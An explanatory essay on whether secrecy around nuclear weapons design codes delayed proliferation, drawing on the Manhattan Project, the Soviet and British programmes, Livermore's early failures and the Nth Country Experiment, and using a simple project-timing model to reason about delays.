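# Did keeping weapons design codes secret slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

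## What weapons design codes are and how a delay could be measured

Nuclear weapons design codes are computer programs that predict how a nuclear weapon will behave. Weapons laboratories write these codes, run them on supercomputers, and rely on them to design new weapons and maintain old ones. The United States keeps its design codes secret and restricts access to certain related programs that reactor engineers and medical physicists use. One purpose of these restrictions is to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They have done so if any country got its first bomb, or a better bomb, later than it would have with the codes.

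The effect of keeping codes secret is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a programme would have run with free access to them. A country builds its first bomb only once, under the restrictions of the time, and other governments withhold much more than codes. Programmes can also be slow for reasons other than restrictions. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that much depends on management, and that leaders who undermine their scientists' professionalism thwart their own projects. Secrecy about codes is therefore only one of several possible causes of a late bomb.

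### What the codes calculate

A scientific code starts from a model, which is a set of equations for a physical system. The code turns those equations into steps that a computer can carry out, mostly by dividing continuous space and time into small pieces and giving each piece definite values. Running the code produces a simulation, which can take weeks or months for larger problems. Gibson (2025) explains this process in *One byte at a time*, an introduction written for Los Alamos National Laboratory. One of the laboratory's directors told her that Los Alamos has created more than 100 codes over the years, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

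A transport code calculates where neutrons or other particles go in a given arrangement of materials and what they hit. Many transport codes use the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the answer from a large random sample of particle histories. Reactor operators and designers of radiation shields need such calculations every day, and anyone can now download a free transport code such as OpenMC or Geant4.

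A hydrodynamics code calculates how materials move and deform under extreme pressure. By itself, it does not model nuclear reactions.

A design code combines both kinds of calculation and adds the energy that nuclear reactions release. Combining them is the hard part because each piece affects the others. When the material moves, it changes the arrangement the particles travel through, and the energy they release moves the material again. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order on who may see such information, likewise describes "weapon design codes" as programs that combine hydrodynamics and radiation transport with fission or thermonuclear burn. (A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion.) One program seldom models the whole explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, points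 out that separate stages of a thermonuclear explosion need quite different codes, and that the results stay approximate until designers adjust the codes to match real tests, a step called calibration.

The phrase "getting the codes" can refer to several things that come in separate files. The source code is the program as its programmers wrote it, which a skilled reader can study and alter. The executable is the version a computer runs, and it reveals much less about the program's methods. Data libraries hold measured properties of materials, such as how readily a given nucleus absorbs a neutron. An input file describes the object the user wants to simulate, and without one a design code does not describe any particular weapon.

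The distinction matters for any claim about delay because each file saves a different sort of work. A stolen input file for a real warhead reveals its design, much as a stolen drawing would. If a programme obtained such a file together with the source code and then sped up, the input file might be the reason, rather than the code.

### How governments keep codes back

American law restricts weapons information mainly through a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, describes this as the "born secret" rule, under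 which sensitive weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, even if its author never saw a government document. On that reading, a private citizen who wrote a working design code at home would have created classified information.

According to *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a Department of Energy text, nuclear weapons are so destructive that governments need extraordinary measures "to slow their spread". Since the law aims to slow the spread rather than stop it, it is fair to judge the secrecy of codes by whether it caused a delay.

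In 2011 the Department of Energy gave design codes further protection within this system. It created a need-to-know category, Sigma 18, titled "Control of Complete Designs", which covered both the codes and the designs themselves. The order of August 2026 abolished the category, but the codes are still not public, because access to any nuclear weapon data requires a clearance and a need to know.

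Sigma 18 is still useful to a historian because its definition comes close to an official statement of how much a code would help a weapons program. The Department of Energy described the contents as information that would let a country establish or improve a nuclear capability "without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development". This description concerns design effort, not the time the country would need to produce the material for a bomb. It also groups codes with complete designs, so it doesn't show how much the codes alone would help.

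Export law is the main restriction on codes that are not classified. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes MCNP, a transport code from Los Alamos, and SCALE, a set of reactor and safety codes. Both fall under Part 810 of the federal energy regulations. US persons and citizens of listed countries can apply for a copy, while everyone else can get at most restricted or cloud access, decided case by case. Each licence covers one named person and one version of the program, and even a system administrator who could open the files needs one. RSICC supplies only the executable unless applicants explain why they need the source code, and MCNP users download the nuclear data separately. According to RSICC, the controls exist because software is an "enabling technology" that can aid proliferation.

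These are limits on who gets a copy, but many people do get one. RSICC (2025) reported distributing 5,027 packages in fiscal 2024, including 1,530 to universities.

The limits were looser still in the 1980s, when several of the programmes of interest were running. The evidence comes from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1989), a General Accounting Office audit for the Senate. The Department of Energy then ran a software centre with more than 1,400 codes. Buyers in countries the Department listed as sensitive could obtain well over half of them, once a code was two years old and officials had reviewed the request. Some of the codes were first developed in the weapons programme. One family of stress-analysis programs had gone to about 500 organisations, including car makers and electric utilities. Buyers had to agree not to pass a code on, but the Department could not enforce this.

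So a country "without access" in those years usually lacked the classified design codes but could still buy a fair amount of related software, or its scientists could borrow it from colleagues abroad. This makes any comparison between countries with and without codes less clear. It also means that testing the effect of classification is different from testing the effect of export controls, even when both tests include the same country.

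### The other ingredients of a bomb

Codes are one item on a longer list. Historical programmes ran short of different things, and four ingredients are enough to compare them.

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes industrial plant, and Hymans reports that specialists generally regard this as the hardest step in making a weapon. He counts 17 dedicated weapons projects between the 1940s and the 2000s. Only India's, which was officially for a "peaceful" explosive, had separated fissile material readily available at the start. The other 16 had to wait for material, however much they knew about design.

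Explicit knowledge is whatever people can write down and copy, such as reports, drawings and codes. Secrecy can restrict this knowledge but hardly affects the other things a weapons programme needs. Even insiders find the value of explicit knowledge hard to judge. GAO showed government classification officials the abstracts of six unclassified laboratory reports that Iraq, Israel and Pakistan had all obtained, and the officials said the reports could help a weapons programme. One official, from Sandia National Laboratories, changed his mind after reading the full reports.

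Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and pass on in person. Wellerstein argues for its importance using the case of Howard Morland, a journalist without extensive scientific training who worked out the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and conversations. The government went to court to stop his article but dropped the case, and *The Progressive* magazine printed it in 1979. Wellerstein concludes that information had not been the obstacle, because a builder would still have needed materials, know-how, long experience with fission weapons and a well-staffed nuclear industry. Codes also require tacit knowledge. The head of computational physics at Los Alamos told Gibson that there are very many ways to get a large calculation wrong, and a newcomer with a copied program has no senior colleague to spot the error.

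The last ingredient is nuclear tests, which show whether a design works and provide measurements for checking a code. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory now uses codes to certify weapons without nuclear tests. It can do this partly because, it says, the codes have been fine-tuned over the years for the weapons already in service.

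To some extent, a weapons program can substitute one ingredient for another. A government may be able to explode a device to learn what it cannot calculate, and it will rely more on calculation if it cannot test. The same code might therefore save one country a great deal of time and another none, depending on what else each has.

### A rule for counting the years

When several tasks in a project run side by side, the one that finishes last is the binding constraint, because it sets the date of the whole project. Any other task has slack, the amount of time it can slip without delaying the project. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, used these project-management tools to look for the critical tasks in an imagined programme, from uranium ore to finished weapons. A much smaller version of their analysis is enough to study secrecy.

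Suppose that a programme needs M years to produce its fissile material and D years to arrive at a design, with free access to foreign codes. The two efforts run in parallel. Final assembly can begin only when both are complete, and it takes another W years. Then

programme length = max(M, D) + W

where max means the larger of the two numbers. Now suppose that secrecy about codes adds s years to the design work. The programme takes max(M, D + s) + W instead, and subtracting one length from the other gives

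delay = max(M, D + s) − max(M, D).

Assembly time is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. If design would have finished after the material anyway, the programme is delayed by the full s years. If design would have finished first, the slack of M − D years reduces the delay, to zero if it is at least s years. Three invented programmes, each with s = 3, show the range of possible delays.

| Material, M | Design with codes, D | Design without codes, D + s | Wait for the slower task, with codes | Wait for the slower task, without codes | Delay |
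|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 years | 7 years | 10 years | 10 years | 0 years |
| 10 years | 8 years | 11 years | 10 years | 11 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 6 years | 9 years | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years |

The designers lose three years in every row. In the first, nobody outside the design office would notice.

Historians cannot observe D and s separately. At best, they can learn from the record when the material was ready (M) and when the design was ready under secrecy (D + s). If the design was ready first, secrecy did not delay the programme, however large s was. If the material was ready first, the delay from secrecy cannot exceed the time the material sat waiting, and it may well be shorter, because the design might have been late even with codes. In the third invented programme, the material waits four years and secrecy accounts for three of them. It is therefore easier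 to establish that secrecy caused no delay than to establish how long a delay it caused.

The rule also implies that the delays from code secrecy and material controls do not simply add up. If export controls on enrichment equipment raised M from 5 to 10 years for the third programme, they would delay the bomb by four years with free access to codes. Secrecy alone would delay it by three, as the table shows. Both together would delay it by only four, because the wait for material would give the designers enough time to finish without the codes. Secrecy therefore adds less delay when fissile material is better guarded.

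By contrast, a government that already has a stock of material and wants a better weapon has an M close to zero. Design then probably sets the date, and secrecy could delay the weapon by the full s years. If secrecy about codes has ever caused a measurable delay (extra time that can be attributed to this control rather than to other causes), the rule suggests looking for it in second-generation weapons, above all the hydrogen bomb.

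All this assumes that M and D are independent, but they can affect each other. A cautious government might put off building an expensive plant until its designers are confident. Slow design work would then lengthen M as well, and the delay it caused would look like part of the material schedule. A state can also speed up its project by moving resources to the critical tasks, according to the analysis by Harney and colleagues. If secrecy makes design the critical task, extra people and money may recover part of the lost time.

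The rule misses two other effects of secrecy. A government without good codes may accept a cruder weapon, one that is heavier or less certain to work, rather than wait for a better design. Its first bomb then arrives on schedule, but secrecy has reduced its quality. Other governments never try to build a bomb. Hymans separates the question of whether a state will seek the bomb from the question of how fast it could succeed, and a list of programme lengths can help answer only the second. A country that gave up before starting because design looked too difficult leaves no programme to time. A similar problem arises in judging the effect of publishing a secret, as Morland's article did. According to Wellerstein, no country developed hydrogen bombs for the first time in the remaining years of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. That fits his view that the secret was not what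 held countries back, but the result would have been the same if no other country capable of building a hydrogen bomb had wanted one.

### What a real delay would leave behind

The most direct evidence of a delay would be a state that had fissile material but no weapon design to use it in. Secrecy could have delayed the weapon by at most the time the material sat unused. Material can also sit unused because leaders have not decided to go ahead, or because a test site or a missile is unfinished, so documents need to show that designers were stuck on a problem that foreign codes would have solved.

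If a programme sped up after obtaining codes, that would be another sign that lacking them had slowed it. But governments tend to seek foreign technology when they are also raising budgets and hiring staff, and codes rarely come without designs or advisers, so any of these could explain the faster progress. The case would be convincing if the codes came without this other help and design work in particular sped up.

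Finally, if secrecy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, states with access to another country's codes should have developed weapons faster than states without it. This comparison can seldom isolate the effect of the codes, because a close ally may receive other weapon data at the same time. According to the Department of Energy, US rules let foreign nationals see nuclear weapon data only under formal agreements for cooperation, and this data covers design, manufacture and performance as well as codes.

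Any such gap would also have to be larger than the errors in the dates. The usual measure, which Hymans adopts, runs from the decision to seek the bomb to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to the date untested weapons enter service. He describes the resulting data as "hardly unimpeachable". North Korea's end date is 2006 or 2009, depending on whether its failed first test counts, and that three-year difference is as large as s in the invented examples. One widely used dataset lists Argentina as having pursued the bomb for twelve years, although Hymans's own research found no weapons project there.

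## The first bombs, built without design codes: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built their first atomic bombs without design codes like those weapons laboratories use today. People did the extensive calculations with desk calculators and office machines. A country therefore does not need a modern code to build a first fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei.

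It is harder to say whether American secrecy slowed the Soviet Union and Britain, because each had obtained a different share of what the Americans knew. Soviet scientists had documents from a spy, and British scientists had worked on the American bomb. A second American laboratory, at Livermore in California, could read everything the first had written down, but its early tests still failed.

### Los Alamos and its human computers

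Los Alamos opened in 1943 to design the bomb while plants elsewhere produced the fissile material. The design took far more people than some physicists had expected. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe this in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

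Much of the extra work was practical. The first design used a gun to fire one piece of fissile material into another. The laboratory had hoped to get a suitable gun from the military but had to develop its own. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because its only plutonium came in tiny samples, which they were good at handling. In 1944 it discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from those samples, and in July it abandoned the plutonium gun. The replacement used implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the fissile material inward. No earlier use of explosives had required such precision, so the laboratory had to learn how to make suitable ones.

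The calculations began with a group of human computers, people who did arithmetic for scientists. In *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, describes about a dozen volunteers in the spring of 1943, many of them wives of the scientific staff. The group grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, broke each problem into small steps on a form, which the computers worked through on mechanical desk calculators. They did the more important calculations twice to catch errors.

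By late 1943 the group could not keep up, so the laboratory ordered punched-card machines, which IBM made mainly for business accounting. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) dates their arrival to 4 April 1944. To preserve secrecy, nobody told IBM where the machines were going, so three physicists, including Richard Feynman, assembled them.

The machines could not store a program as a modern computer does, so programmers drew a wiring diagram for each operation. Operators wired a control board to match, then carried decks of cards from one machine to the next. In Archer's example, averaging two numbers took eleven steps on three machines.

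The staff had already rehearsed the first implosion calculation by hand in March, with each person doing one operation and passing the result along. In April Feynman raced the people against the machines, and the people kept pace for about two days before tiring. At first the machines completed fewer than one problem a month. Between April and July 1945 they completed 12 using the same equations, mostly because the work was better organised. Feynman had got permission to tell the operators what they were working on, and the operators had found ways to run up to three problems at once.

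Archer reasonably calls this punched-card procedure the first hydrodynamic code, since it followed moving material in small time steps, as later hydrodynamics codes do. Numerical simulation therefore existed when the first bombs were built, though codes for electronic computers did not. Lewis considers the computing essential to Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the designers did not entirely trust the machines' results and also experimented with non-nuclear implosions, which were less reassuring than the mathematical model.

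No other country had a design code to withhold from the Americans, so that kind of secrecy could not have delayed their project. The task that determined when each bomb was ready seems to have differed between the two designs. Los Alamos expected to have enough enriched uranium for only one weapon by the summer of 1945, and the United States dropped that weapon on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, that there would not have been enough uranium for another before January 1946. The uranium supply therefore probably determined when the first bomb was ready. The laboratory expected enough plutonium for several weapons but was unsure until the Trinity test that implosion would work, so design may well have been the last task finished for the plutonium bomb.

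### The Soviet Union: a stolen design and a late reactor

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. Later that year the documents reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one was safer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity.

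Soviet designers needed more than a description of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that when Khariton asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons centre, he had to explain why he wanted so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. In his account, the information from Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had a reason to emphasise his staff's work over that of the spies, but a diagram would not have removed the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi list. The Soviet team had to learn to make large, uniform explosive castings and detonate them simultaneously, and in 1948 it brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead the engineering.

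The copy also needed plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to build the industry to make it. According to a history by the Nuclear Museum, Soviet scientists achieved their first chain reaction, in an experimental reactor, on 25 December 1946, but did not get their first production reactor working satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. By then, more than three of the four years had passed. In less than one more year, the programme produced the plutonium, made it into a bomb and tested it.

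These dates suggest that the supply of fissile material limited how soon the Soviet Union could test a bomb. According to a review by the historian David Holloway, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, says that the scientists had a timetable of two and a half years and that reactor problems delayed the test by eighteen months. Those periods add up to the full four years, so on this account design caused none of the overrun. A blog is weak support for such a precise claim, and a firmer conclusion would also need the date on which Khariton's design was ready. If it was ready before the plutonium, a foreign design code could not have brought the test forward.

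Espionage may still have helped by saving the Soviet programme from pursuing several approaches at once. The Soviets knew that the plutonium bomb had worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium first, without an equally rapid effort to enrich uranium. Secrets about the bomb can therefore also affect how soon a country has the material for one. But this help did not depend on secret calculations. The American government disclosed in 1945, in its official history, the Smyth Report, that the project had produced both materials.

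Information also made little difference until the Soviet government decided to act on it. During the war, Soviet agents sent what The Independent's review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb calls a "running commentary" on the American project, but Moscow failed to exploit it. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union also had to find uranium, which it got from East Germany, Czechoslovakia, and mines in Central Asia that used prison labour.

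### Britain: experienced people without their papers

Britain, unlike the Soviet Union, started with people who had helped to make the bomb. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, across most of its divisions. Rudolf Peierls led the implosion group from the summer of 1944, and Geoffrey Taylor supplied much of the laboratory's understanding of the physics of implosion. Congress ended the collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the written records stayed in the United States.

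When Britain began its own bomb project in 1947, it too decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. The former Los Alamos scientists wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laborious work of the original project. Fuchs, whose spying nobody had yet discovered, was especially useful because he remembered the work well and had taken documents with him.

MacKenzie and Spinardi find that the manual saved less work than its writers had hoped. The scientists could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they did not know how to make every component. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for instance, was sketchy. They had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in America. A 1944 plan had allowed for fewer than 400 staff at the whole atomic research establishment, including its reactor work. By early 1952 the programme had more than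 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that October, five years after work began.

One British episode comes close to the kind of delay a foreign code might have prevented. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembling it in the air. Assembly in flight raised a new safety problem, and in September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, changed the design. A team then used mechanical calculators to work out how the new version should behave, much as their predecessors had done at Los Alamos. The designers changed it again in 1951. A good code would have made this work easier.

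It is less clear that a code would have led to an earlier test. In the last year the team was still solving problems with cavities in uranium castings, the firing circuit, the plating of components and the supply of plutonium. Explosive trials did not give the designers the reassurance they needed until the summer of 1952. Any time saved on calculations would probably have been spent waiting for this other work to finish. Some government organisations also refused to release skilled people, and Britain had fewer resources than the United States for producing fissile material. Nobody can say confidently whether design problems or plutonium supply determined the date of the test, because both remained problems into the final year.

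Comparing Britain's progress before and after 1958 cannot show whether access to design codes sped up its weapons development. That year, the United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which reopened the exchange of nuclear weapons information. Britain had already tested a fission bomb and, in 1957, a hydrogen bomb, so renewed access could have hastened only later warheads. Britain went on to manufacture warheads based on American designs. A government that has a complete, tested design no longer needs to do much of the work for which a code is useful, so even if British warheads did arrive faster after 1958, the codes could not be credited.

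### Livermore: full access and two failures

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Most of its first scientists came from a group of about 40 people at the University of California, Berkeley, and few had designed a nuclear weapon. Relations with Los Alamos were tense, but Livermore staff with the right clearances could see its diagrams and data, and Los Alamos gave some technical help. Livermore also had computing from the start. Archer writes that Teller, one of its founders, and the mathematician John von Neumann made sure computing was a core part of the laboratory.

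Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. Livermore's staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but observers from Los Alamos had time to photograph it. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955.

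Livermore is especially useful for studying delay because, unlike the Soviet and British programmes, it could draw on the existing American stock of fissile material. It hardly had to wait for material, so it spent the time before its first success designing, building and testing. That took two and a half years, slightly longer than the 27 months that Lewis, in an article for the laboratory, gives for the two wartime Los Alamos designs. If access to documents and computers were enough for quick success, Livermore should have been much faster.

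But Livermore deliberately chose designs unlike those of its rival, Los Alamos, apparently hoping to make smaller weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this partly caused the failures, and Dennis cites both the novel designs and the designers' inexperience.

Other countries' first tests suggest that the novelty of Livermore's design mattered a great deal. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese designers were newcomers too, and most had less access to American knowledge than Livermore did, but their first tests all succeeded. If inexperience alone were enough to make a bomb fail, some of those tests should have failed too. Livermore also tested less than seven months after it opened, whereas the foreign programmes spent years preparing. Having material to spare probably made it easier for Livermore to take a risk.

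Livermore is thus good evidence that having documents and computers is not enough to make a new design work, but we can learn little from it about copying, because nobody there tried to copy. Codes would also have been less reliable for unfamiliar designs, since designers calibrate them against past tests. A country that wanted only a crude bomb of a known type might have gained more from the same access.

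### Why the copies took so long

The table below shows the four cases. Each time runs to the first successful test, counted from opening for the two American laboratories and from the start of the national programme for the other two.

| Programme | Knowledge from earlier weapons work | Source of fissile material | Time to first successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | None | New American plants | 27 months |
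| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Description and diagram from Fuchs | New Soviet industry | 4 years |
| Britain, 1947–52 | Scientists from Los Alamos and a manual from memory | New British industry | 5 years |
| Livermore, 1952–55 | Los Alamos documents and some help | Existing American stock | 2½ years |

MacKenzie and Spinardi explain this pattern by tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice, an argument they first published in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). If written knowledge were enough, they reason, a country with fissile material and a detailed diagram could build a bomb by following the instructions. If skill is also needed, that country has to develop it again, and there is no reason in principle to expect this to be easier the second time. The resulting bomb may also differ from the original.

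The Soviet and British programmes fit this prediction. Both set out to copy a working bomb, but they took longer than the Americans had and had to repeat much of the original work. The Soviet device differed slightly from the American one, and the British device differed more. The two sociologists conclude that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If everyone stopped designing and making them for perhaps two generations, the skill might disappear, and a later government would have to reinvent the bomb with only the old papers to help.

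MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise that the long schedules are the weakest part of this argument. Apart from Livermore, every programme had to produce fissile material while it designed the bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The Soviet programme probably took longer than the American one because of its reactor, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the American design was to copy. Money and urgency also affected the schedules. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore reject any claim that designing a bomb takes a particular number of months or years.

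The successful first tests also count against the idea that weapons skill belongs almost entirely to the people who already have it, since newcomers can evidently acquire enough of it. Some of the missing knowledge may not have been tacit, either. Metallurgists and explosives engineers had their own textbooks, and a physicist who couldn't cast an explosive may have lacked only another profession's written knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history points to skill, but they admit that historians have seldom investigated the question directly.

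They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who told them that judgement was indispensable even with modern codes. Some of the staff had a motive to think so, because if designers need experience with nuclear tests to become good, that is an argument against a test ban. The authors answer that the role of judgement was not denied by the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. In a later chapter, *Nuclear Weapons Experts* (1998), Spinardi writes that the content and significance of this knowledge are always open to debate, and that the disagreements follow social interests.

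A more modest version of the claim survives these objections. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but makes early failures more common and the programme slower and more expensive. He takes his cases and much of his evidence from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so he does not independently confirm their claim. But the detailed histories support him, because Soviet and British teams had good written descriptions of the bomb and still spent years learning to make its parts. Even with a design code, they would have had to cast the explosives and purify the plutonium, which limits how much time a code could have saved them.

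The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that such knowledge is spread over many trades and changes rather than dying out. Much of the evidence that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected fits this view. Their account of bomb-making includes machinists and explosives workers as well as physicists, and they acknowledge that people can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. Those trades would remain if bomb design stopped. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

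Skill can also be built into equipment that anyone with the money can buy. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, companies built machines that carried out the method, and a newcomer only had to learn to use one.

Computing has changed in the same way. In 1950 the British could make up for a missing code with a team of people at mechanical calculators, so secrecy about American calculations delayed them by at most the time this took. As laboratories put more of their experience into software, a foreign code could replace more of a newcomer's work. The first bombs therefore show that a fission weapon can be built without a design code, but they don't show how much time a modern code might save.

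## The Nth Country Experiment: a weapon design from open sources, 1964–1967

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began testing whether a country could design a nuclear weapon from published information alone. It assigned the task to two young physicists who had never worked on weapons, added a third in 1965, and denied all three access to classified documents and secret codes. They finished the design and a report on it by December 1966. The laboratory imposed this secrecy deliberately and recorded what happened, whereas historians have to infer how secrecy affected the Soviet and British programmes.

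The experiment was named after the "Nth country problem", the worry that an unknown number of additional countries might get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published the most recently declassified papers on the project, American analysts had once asked which country would be the fourth to get it, and began to use the phrase after France did so in 1960. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

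### The rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) identifies two main technical problems for a new nuclear state: making the fissile material and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, handled the physicists' technical questions. His colleague A. J. Hudgins set the rules, which called for a "credible" design with a "militarily significant yield". Hudgins explained only that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) confirms that the physicists never received a target yield.

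David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden all earned their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solids and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics or hydrodynamics, but he had seen an exhibit that used mousetraps and ping-pong balls to imitate a chain reaction. Selden knew little nuclear physics and tried to show off what he knew when he applied to Livermore. He found it strange that his interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

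The three could read anything unclassified, as long as they recorded the source of each piece of information. Because any weapon design they produced would be "born secret", the laboratory had to give them security clearances for their own work.

They could also ask a committee of senior staff for experiments and computations, but only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by their reaction. The committee answered only what they asked. Dobson and colleagues compare it to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that a road goes to Boston but does not mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

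Computing worked the same way. The physicists specified a problem, Livermore ran the calculation, and they received the results but "not the codes themselves". The computers were among the best of their day, though any modern desktop would far outperform them, as Wellerstein remarked in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*. The physicists therefore lacked the secret codes but had good computers, unclassified programs and people who knew how to use them. A country that also lacked those resources would have been worse off than Livermore's imaginary one.

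Livermore left out the practical side of bomb-making. The physicists did not have to make fissile material, and they could assume that a workshop would turn any material into any shape they wanted.

### Two and a half years of part-time work

Livermore expected the experiment to last a year. Dobson and Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964, and Selden joined full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966, when he took a regular job at the laboratory.

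They began by reading. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb could work, and they had two decades of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Dobson later told an interviewer that this literature meant a designer would need far fewer preliminary experiments, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

By December 1965, after 19 months, the physicists had their first complete design. They had already decided that they could not submit anything until they had done further calculations, which they expected to take a month or two. The calculations led them to what they called a "completely new level of understanding", and they redesigned the weapon. They had a first version of the new design in April 1966, submitted a revised version as final in September, and finished the full draft of their report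 in December. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long this would take.

The total effort came to about three person-years. Dobson and colleagues estimate that almost half went into the final report and other documents, although the physicists also found that writing clarified their ideas. The arrangements for asking questions also slowed them down, because they spent a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers, and at first they put off some questions for fear of looking foolish.

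In April 1967 Livermore ran a "hypothetical test", giving the physicists results as if their device had exploded. The committee then threw a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club".

### Success, with a critique attached

Livermore judged the experiment a success. Dobson and Selden briefed American officials and laboratories on it until the summer of 1968, and Frank told those audiences that everything about it was classified except that it had used open sources and had succeeded. Robert Fulton, a State Department official who had heard the briefing, called the design "workable". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying privately that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

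Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a more skeptical critique, which Frank included in the summary report. They compared the design's predicted performance with Livermore's own detailed calculations, which used "codes unavailable to the Nth Country physicists", and found that two of the designers' numbers disagreed with the results. They added that the designers had very little firm information about one important property of the device. Because the outcome was extremely sensitive, they thought confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted".

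Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, took the critique as a reason to stop citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. He pointed out that nothing in the released text showed that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to work. He suspected it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though he called this a hunch. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also considers the outcome undetermined.

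The papers released in January 2025 weaken Wellerstein's objection. They show that Frank called the experiment a success at the time, when he had access to the laboratory's calculations, so the case for its success no longer depends on Dobson's memory of a remark. But Frank had helped to run the experiment, and the released passages do not explain what he counted as success. Livermore had asked for a credible design, and a design could be credible even if its yield fell well short of what its designers predicted.

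Dobson's recollection is harder to use as evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he and Selden did not learn whether their design could work until after their last briefing at Livermore. But Dobson and colleagues write that the laboratory gave the two men the results of the hypothetical test in April 1967. Perhaps they received only the measurements that a real test would have produced and had to draw their own conclusions. The phrase "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" could also describe explosions of quite different sizes.

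### What the secret codes added

The disagreement that Eby and Germain found is the experiment's most direct evidence about the value of secret codes. The Department of Energy removed both sets of numbers before releasing the report, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart they were. The critics did call for "conservatism" in predicting the yield, which suggests that the physicists had predicted too large an explosion.

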